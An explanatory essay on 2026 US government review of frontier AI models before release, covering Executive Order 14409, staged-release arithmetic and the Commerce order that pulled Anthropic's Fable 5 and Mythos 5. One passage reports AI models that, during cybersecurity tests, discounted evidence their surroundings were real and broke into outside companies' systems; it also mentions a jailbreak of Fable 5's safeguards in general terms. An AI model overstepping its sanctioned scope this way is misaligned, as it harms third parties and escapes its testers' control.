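# Objections to government review of AI models before release: fairness, transparency and the rule of law

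## How the United States came to review AI models before release

Pre-release review is government examination of an AI model before its developer offers it to the public. In the United States it began as voluntary testing by a small technical office in the Commerce Department. It expanded in 2026, when an executive order brought in the intelligence and security agencies, officials asked developers to hold models back, and the government helped decide which customers could use a new model first. Congress passed no law for any of this. Critics with quite different politics, including some who want stricter AI safety rules, object to how the government proceeded, mostly over legal authority, fairness and secrecy.

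A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current models can do. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. A safeguard bypass, or "jailbreak", gets a model to do something its developer set it up to refuse. A bill that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published in July covers attacks that "circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of an AI system. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can delay it, ration it or switch it off, but can do none of these once it has published the weights.

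"Review" is a loose word for at least five different acts:

- Testing a model. Officials probe it for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Nothing need follow from the result.
- Receiving a model early. An agency gets to use the model before other customers do, perhaps to test it and perhaps for its own work.
- Asking for a delay. Officials ask the developer to postpone a launch, and the developer, at least formally, decides.
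- Choosing the first customers. The government helps pick the trusted partners, meaning the organisations allowed to use a new model before general release.
- Ordering a withdrawal. The government uses a legal power to make the developer cut off people who already have access.

The objections are mainly to the government delaying a release, choosing which customers get the model, or ordering it withdrawn. Testing places little burden on a developer that has agreed to it, and early access mostly raises questions about confidentiality. But a delay costs the developer revenue, a customer list excludes some firms, and a withdrawal order disrupts people who have already built on the model. In practice these acts overlap. For example, early access can lead to delay, because an agency that gets a model thirty days before anyone else can ask for more time during that period.

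### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among much else required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities.
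- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let a Commerce Department office test their models.
- 21 May 2026: Trump called off the signing of an executive order on pre-release review.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the June directive).
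- July 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, after a limited preview in which only selected customers could use it.
- 3 August 2026: The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework, an unpublished procedure for pre-release review.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on how they would govern themselves.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force".

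### From testing agreements to an executive order

Testing continued after the repeal of Biden's order ended the reporting duty. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024 with the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Under Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, a PYMNTS article, reports that the two companies renegotiated their agreements to suit the new office. It also reports that CAISI had done more than forty evaluations before deployment by the time of the May 2026 agreements, some of them on unreleased models. CPO Magazine names Google, Microsoft and xAI as the companies that had signed up by the June order.

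These agreements were modest. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other frontier companies. The agreements are also easily confused with a separate set of deals from the same month, which concern the military's use of AI and do not affect when the public gets a model. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, as the White House noted in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

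Mythos turned a technical programme into a White House matter. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it the trigger for the June order. Collin Hogue-Spears, a security executive at the firm Black Duck quoted in CPO Magazine, said more cautiously that Mythos "accelerated the administration's return to pre-release model scrutiny." His account seems more accurate, because CAISI was already testing unreleased models.

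Mythos exposed how little control the government had over its own access to the model. In late April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and helps defend military networks, had the model, as did the Commerce Department's testers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, did not. The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic, Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Anthropic, a private company, was deciding who could use the model, and federal agencies were among those asking for access.

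The order took shape over the following month. Officials planned a voluntary arrangement for sharing models before deployment, with the NSA potentially handling classified tests, according to Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Two days later Trump called off the signing. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He also said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*,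 mentions reports that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March, and other technology leaders had called the president beforehand.

In the version he signed twelve days later, Trump asked for thirty days of early access. The period was ninety days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). So thirty days looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of how long a good test takes. The Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that it is too short to find the risks.

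### The text of Executive Order 14409

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. To bind anyone outside the government, it needs support from the Constitution or a statute. The order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invokes "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" and names no statute as the source of its authority. That wording is common and causes no difficulty as long as the order only instructs officials, but it provides very little legal basis for requiring anything of developers.

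Much of the order is about ordinary cyber defence. Section 2 tells agencies to harden federal networks and sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also tells CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This provision matters for the later argument about customers. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

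Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA sixty days, until 1 August, to set up the review in consultation with other offices.

Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark to test models' hacking ability. A model that passes a set threshold on it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no assurance of seeing its own result. The definition rests on cyber capability alone, so a model that was alarming for another reason, such as its knowledge of pathogens, would not qualify on that account.

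A model can also be given the label without anyone asking for it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." In his reading, the developer has a choice only afterwards, when it decides whether to hand over access.

Section 3(b) directs officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. A developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" that will get the model early, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of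 critical infrastructure.

The order provides for government access to a model up to thirty days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe this as thirty days before release, which sounds like release to the public. The order does not limit how long the partners' own early access can last, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Nor does it require a developer to hold a finished model for thirty days. "Up to" makes thirty days the maximum, and a company could in principle give officials access while it was still finishing the model.

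The order gives even less detail about how partners are chosen. It states a purpose but sets no criteria or number of places. It does not specify who decides if the developer wants to include a customer and the government does not, and it provides no way for an organisation that neither of them picked to seek a place.

Defenders of the order rely on section 3(c), which states that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence, but it is weaker than the explicit prohibition described in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). It does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves "the authority granted by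 law" to every department and agency. The Commerce Department issued the June directive ten days later, and section 3(c) did not prevent it.

Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States. Executive orders routinely include such a clause. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore cannot sue for breach of the order, and neither can a company that the government left off a partner list. To sue, either would need a right under a statute or the Constitution.

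### Who runs the review in December 2026

No single office runs the review, as far as the public record shows. The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered model, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the review under the August framework was meant to involve various administration officials instead of one agency. CAISI, which had done the earlier testing, has no named role in the order. It is involved only through its parent, the Commerce Department, which is one of the offices to be consulted, through the director of NIST. Outsiders have had to guess whom to contact. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked for the framework's publication in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which was addressed to Trump and copied to the Commerce Secretary, the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser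 and the leaders of Congress.

The NSA has been the most visible participant. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August. He did not name any participating company, and Defense One cautioned that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, so the NSA helps decide which models get special handling and is also an eager customer for them.

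New arrangements followed in the autumn, though none was clearly meant for reviewing models before release. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

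The Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's new official term for AI, is supposed to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists three vice chairs: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force's charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". The force must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, and its recommendations are to concern powers that agencies already hold. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White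 House AI task force*.

None of these announced tasks is to examine particular models. The arrangement of June and August therefore appears to still stand as of early December 2026, with the NSA's director setting the threshold and a group of officials from several agencies doing the rest. Clayton is connected to it through his other job, since the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Whether he or the Force has any say over a given release is not public.

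## The national security case for reviewing a model first

The people who defend pre-release review worry mostly about computer security. At its strongest, their case has five premises:

1. The newest models find and exploit software flaws on a scale that human specialists cannot match.
2. A developer cannot fully undo a release.
3. Defenders who get a model before attackers do can use it to repair their systems first.
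4. Only the government has the classified knowledge needed to judge how dangerous a model is.
5. Congress legislates too slowly to keep up with the models.

If all five premises are true, officials should see a model before the public does, and should sometimes hold it back, even without a statute. The evidence for the first premise is good. The argument depends mostly on the claim about defenders, which is true only under certain conditions.

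### What the models can do

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a powerful tool for finding security flaws and warned of a cybersecurity "reckoning" (Ticong, *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch*, 2026). On 7 April it started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to search important software for flaws. About fifty partners joined at first, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

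Finding a flaw is easier than using it to break into a working system, and the best evidence that models can break in came from accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

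The capability is hard to doubt after these incidents. But they support the case for review less than they seem to, because the damage happened during testing, and delaying the public release would not have prevented it. More testing, by the government or anyone else, also means more chances for this kind of accident unless the testers isolate the models properly.

Attackers have used released models too. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group had built its own software around the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, cites the case and stresses that such tooling and the operator's skill matter a great deal. A review that tests only the bare model could therefore underestimate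 what a skilled group can do with it.

There is also a less alarming reading of Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. These made up about 0.5% of the year's total, and VulnCheck identified only two that attackers had exploited. Attackers may have exploited so few because the flaws were of little use to them, or because defenders fixed them first.

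### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in practice. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the government first, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

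Three days earlier, the NSA had said in a public statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. In that advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA called the threat "significant". The two descriptions are compatible because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year therefore still endangers secrets that must be protected for ten years.

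VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption was advancing much faster than the companies had expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

This is probably the best argument for examining models before release. The companies found the weaknesses while very few people could use the models, which gave everyone else some time to prepare. If the models had been public, other people could have looked for the weaknesses too. However, the developers' own researchers made the discoveries, while the government helped decide what to disclose and when, and put its authority behind the repair. The episode is therefore good evidence for testing before release and telling the government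 the results, but weaker evidence that officials need to do the testing.

The NSA reportedly went further and asked companies to pause research on AI-powered cryptography. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic complied, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. On 8 December, the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

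A research pause is different from holding back a finished model, but the reasoning is much the same: keep a dangerous ability away from attackers until the defences are ready. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government on this. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagreed. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed careful disclosure but opposed slowing discovery, since no one can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

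### Can a developer take a release back?

An open-weight release is permanent, yet the current arrangement exempts open-weight models. Release is less clearly permanent for a model that stays on the developer's servers. When the June directive arrived, for example, Anthropic cut off all customers from both models.

But a developer that withdraws a model cannot take back what users already got from it. Someone who spent a week using it to find flaws in other people's software still has the list. A rival can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this to Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The harm from a short release therefore depends on how quickly attackers can extract something useful and how well the developer's safeguards and account checks work.

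### When a head start helps

Giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day favors attackers, even if it seems fair, because defenders need time to install repairs and an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. Defenders have had an advantage in talent, since most people who could break into a bank's computers do not want to, but a model that supplies the skill weakens that advantage. These are the reasons for proposing that defenders get access to a model first.

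Giving some organisations early access to a model works fully only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar ability, whether from the same model or a different one. Those organisations must also be able to repair a large share of the exposed systems.

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in 1,000 systems (all the numbers here are invented). Nobody can find the flaws without such a model, and a defender who has it needs 40 days to make repairs. Approved defenders look after 700 of the systems and get the model on day 0. Everyone else, including attackers, gets it on day 60. A "system-day" is one day in which one unrepaired system faces attackers who have a capable model.

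If the developer released the model to everyone on day 0, all 1,000 systems would be exposed for 40 days, or 40,000 system-days. Under the staged release, the approved defenders finish on day 40, before any attacker has the model. The other 300 systems are exposed from day 60 to day 100, which is 12,000 system-days, or 70% less than if everyone got the model on day 0.

Suppose that attackers get an equally good model from another source on day 10. The 700 approved systems are exposed for 30 days, which makes 21,000 system-days. The other 300 are exposed for 90 days because their owners cannot start until day 60, which adds 27,000. The total is 48,000, so the staged release has done more harm than releasing to everyone at once.

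| Invented case | Release to all on day 0 | Approved defenders first |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have nothing until day 60 | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| Attackers get a similar model on day 20 | 40,000 | 38,000 |
| Attackers get a similar model on day 10 | 40,000 | 48,000 |
| Attackers wait until day 60, but approved defenders hold only 200 systems | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| Attackers get a similar model on day 20, and approved defenders hold only 200 systems | 40,000 | 68,000 |
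| Attackers wait until day 60, but repairs take 200 days | 200,000 | 158,000 |

More generally, let *s* be the share of systems that approved defenders can repair, *R* the repair time in days, and *D* the day of general release. Let *a* be the day on which attackers first get the ability from any source, which is *D* at the latest. Going in stages reduces exposure when

*s* × min(*a*, *R*) > (1 − *s*) × (*D* − *a*)

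The left side is the exposure that approved defenders avoid. The right side is the extra exposure of everyone else, who must wait while attackers already have what they need. In the example, with 700 approved systems, the two sides are equal if attackers get their substitute on day 18.

Defenders' head start is less valuable if repairs are slow or few defenders are approved for early access, but it becomes harmful only if attackers find a substitute for the model while other defenders are still waiting. A longer delay is therefore not necessarily safer, because once attackers have a substitute, each further day hurts the defenders without access without protecting anyone.

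The example leaves out the safeguards on a public model, which would stop some attackers, so releasing to everyone may be less dangerous than the table suggests. It also leaves out the protection an approved company can give to people who never use the model. If the company repairs a widely used operating system, its customers only need to install the update. The share *s* should therefore count every system that the approved group can get repaired, including those owned by others.

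### Repair times and the length of the lead

The public evidence on repair is discouraging. Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, which let anyone use their code and often rely on volunteers. In November, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

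Some of the findings also waste the volunteers' time. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner as vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck.

In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and thought only part of the criticism held up. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and repair quietly, which probably explains much of the gap between its 38,000 findings and the 129,000 flaws Anthropic had reported by October. A raw count also gives equal weight to trivial and dangerous flaws, while sensible defenders repair the dangerous ones first. Still, the security experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* agreed that repair is the bottleneck.

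It is unclear how long defenders have. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that China was about six months behind at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A source in the December Reuters story mentioned estimates of only 90 days. These figures come from different people and concern AI in general, so they are a poor measure of any trend in hacking ability. RUSI is sceptical of such estimates, but says that the gap on cyber tests has narrowed sharply and that some open-weight models are now close to the frontier. It thinks closed models are still ahead at the hardest part, reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

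Attackers do not have to wait for China to catch up if another available model can already do what they need. It is therefore important to show that a particular model adds something new, and Anthropic disputed the government's evidence on Fable 5. Two companies made the cryptography findings separately, so holding back one company's model would have achieved little unless the others waited too.

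However, running a good model on a large scale takes a lot of computing power. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. An attacker with an equally good model but much less computing power can search less software with it.

With a lead of three to six months, a large company that controls its own software and can push out updates has a reasonable chance of making its most urgent repairs in time. Judging by the ledger, most volunteer-run projects do not. Fixing cryptography takes longer still, and even two companies that call their own effort aggressive expect to need until 2027. The order's thirty-day window may be enough to test a model and warn the owners of the worst-affected systems, but most repairs would come after it closed.

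The reported research pause looks doubtful on the same reasoning. Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, according to one of Reuters' sources. If rivals are 90 days behind in this field, that is about two thirds of the lead. The public warning came only on 2 December, so for most of the pause most defenders did not know they had anything to repair. The pause makes more sense as a precaution against theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work, and nobody can steal results that do not exist yet. But the pause does nothing to prevent independent discovery, and the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

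### The defenders left out

Glasswing began with only about fifty organisations, but these may cover a large share of the world's systems if they make the software that others run. Anthropic has since widened access, and in October it merged its programmes for security professionals into three tiers.

Organisations gain least if they run unusual, old or home-made software, because no approved supplier is repairing it for them, or if they cannot install updates quickly. A rural hospital, one of the June order's examples, could have both problems. Giving such a hospital a frontier model would not help much without staff to act on the results.

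The American approach poses a separate problem for foreign defenders. RUSI complains that it leaves out every other country, and that the June directive showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight. Attackers can target systems in any country. A European power company that cannot use the model is in the same position as the 300 waiting systems in the example, but with no date for its wait to end. RUSI expects such treatment to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. American officials might reasonably put American systems first, but attacks abroad can also harm those systems, because networks are connected and American companies depend on foreign suppliers.

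### What the government adds

A developer can provide the head start without government review, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos and chose the first Glasswing partners two months before the order. Government review helps if a developer would otherwise release too early, choose the wrong partners or misjudge the danger.

The claim about classified knowledge concerns the last of these. A developer can measure what its model does, but it usually cannot know whether a foreign intelligence service already has the same ability, or which American networks that service is preparing to attack. Those facts determine whether a delay would gain any time. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. This is plausible for code-breaking but seems too strong for testing in general, since CAISI had already done dozens of evaluations. The companies'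 disclosures also suggest that the NSA was learning from the companies about AI's progress in its own speciality.

Secret knowledge does not make the tests more reliable either. As RUSI notes, the developers concede that many of their evaluations are only stand-ins for real operations and that the results change with the software around the model. A classified benchmark probably has similar problems.

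The NSA also has mixed motives, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Officials who learn of a flaw use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose it or keep it for spying. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that this process is tilted toward keeping flaws secret. If officials keep a flaw that they found during early access, American spies get the head start and the repair never begins. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets.

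### Whether Congress is too slow

The administration had a signed order eight weeks after the launch of Glasswing. In July the Congressional Research Service could cite only proposals in Congress, including a 2025 bill to require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The European Union has a published law that lets its AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but that law took more than three years to pass.

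So the premise holds for the first few months and supports an emergency measure, but it becomes less convincing the longer the measure lasts. It also has little bearing on how officials proceed in the meantime, since an agency can publish criteria without waiting for Congress.

### Seeing a model and stopping it

Most of the benefits so far come from early access, if the developer is willing to wait. In May, officials were discussing a review that would not necessarily let them block a release, according to Ticong. The power to block a release matters when the developer refuses to wait. The case for using it is strongest when repairs are under way, attackers have no substitute for the model and a few more weeks would make a real difference.

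Many critics of the 2026 arrangement accept part of the security case. RUSI writes that government access is "neither novel nor necessarily illegitimate" and sees reasonable arguments for releasing the most capable models in stages, but it does not endorse a government veto. Goldwasser accepts limits on disclosure but not on research. Some of those who attacked the June restrictions as improvised licensing go further and think some government control over access to the very best models is necessary. They object to how officials exercised that control. RUSI's main complaint is similarly that the government set a classified threshold and took access ahead of everyone else, on criteria that nobody outside can see.

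## The order that took two models offline, and its legal basis

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, officials stopped a model that was already on sale, which went further than seeing one early. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred the company from letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

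Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreigner access, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Export law does not count permanent residents as foreigners, so green-card holders in the United States could in principle have kept using the models.

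The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. It said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data.

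### The calls before the letter

The order came together in about a day. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on the Thursday about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Senior officials met on the Friday morning, then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, but the officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

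A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ..." (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

Anthropic said that in the weeks before launch it had worked with American officials and others to test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If that is right, Anthropic had passed a pre-release review, and the order still came three days after the release.

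### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Officials gave several explanations, some of them anonymously:

- Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He did not set out the facts behind this.
- An administration official said that another company had got past the safeguards. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*.
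- David Sacks, by then the former AI czar, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted by Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.
- The government was also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

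These explanations could all be true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a bypass with a better safeguard, and it could cut off a doubtful partner. But if the government needed time to protect its own networks, there was nothing for Anthropic to fix.

Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the bypass had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading companies.

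Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, gave more evidence. It said that several less capable models had found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to produce one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce that demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

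Anthropic did this testing itself, in its own defence. But more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, and the government has not published a rebuttal. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

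The officials could have made a better argument than the ones they made in public. On the Friday afternoon, they knew that a bypass existed but not how far anyone could extend it. A few harmless results do not show that the method would never yield a harmful one. That uncertainty could justify a pause of some days while the NSA and Anthropic investigated. It is harder to see how it justified withholding the technical grounds from the company that had to fix the problem.

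### How the models came back

Anthropic did not sue. Its technical staff met officials in Washington, and the two sides talked almost daily for two weeks.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 companies and agencies. The ban on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and of a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

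Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. The order had lasted eighteen days. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so fixing a problem that Anthropic considered minor made the service somewhat less useful to customers.

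Anthropic also made promises about future models. It would give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to help the government's testers, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government research. The company presented this partly as a continuation of existing work. Most of these promises have little to do with one narrow bypass. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce did not publish the conditions, so another developer cannot tell whether the classifier would have been enough.

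On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard, what would persuade him to lift the order and who would decide.

### The Export Control Reform Act and the private letter

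The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main source of power over "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Much of this system relies on a public list, where an exporter looks up its product and the destination to see whether it needs a licence.

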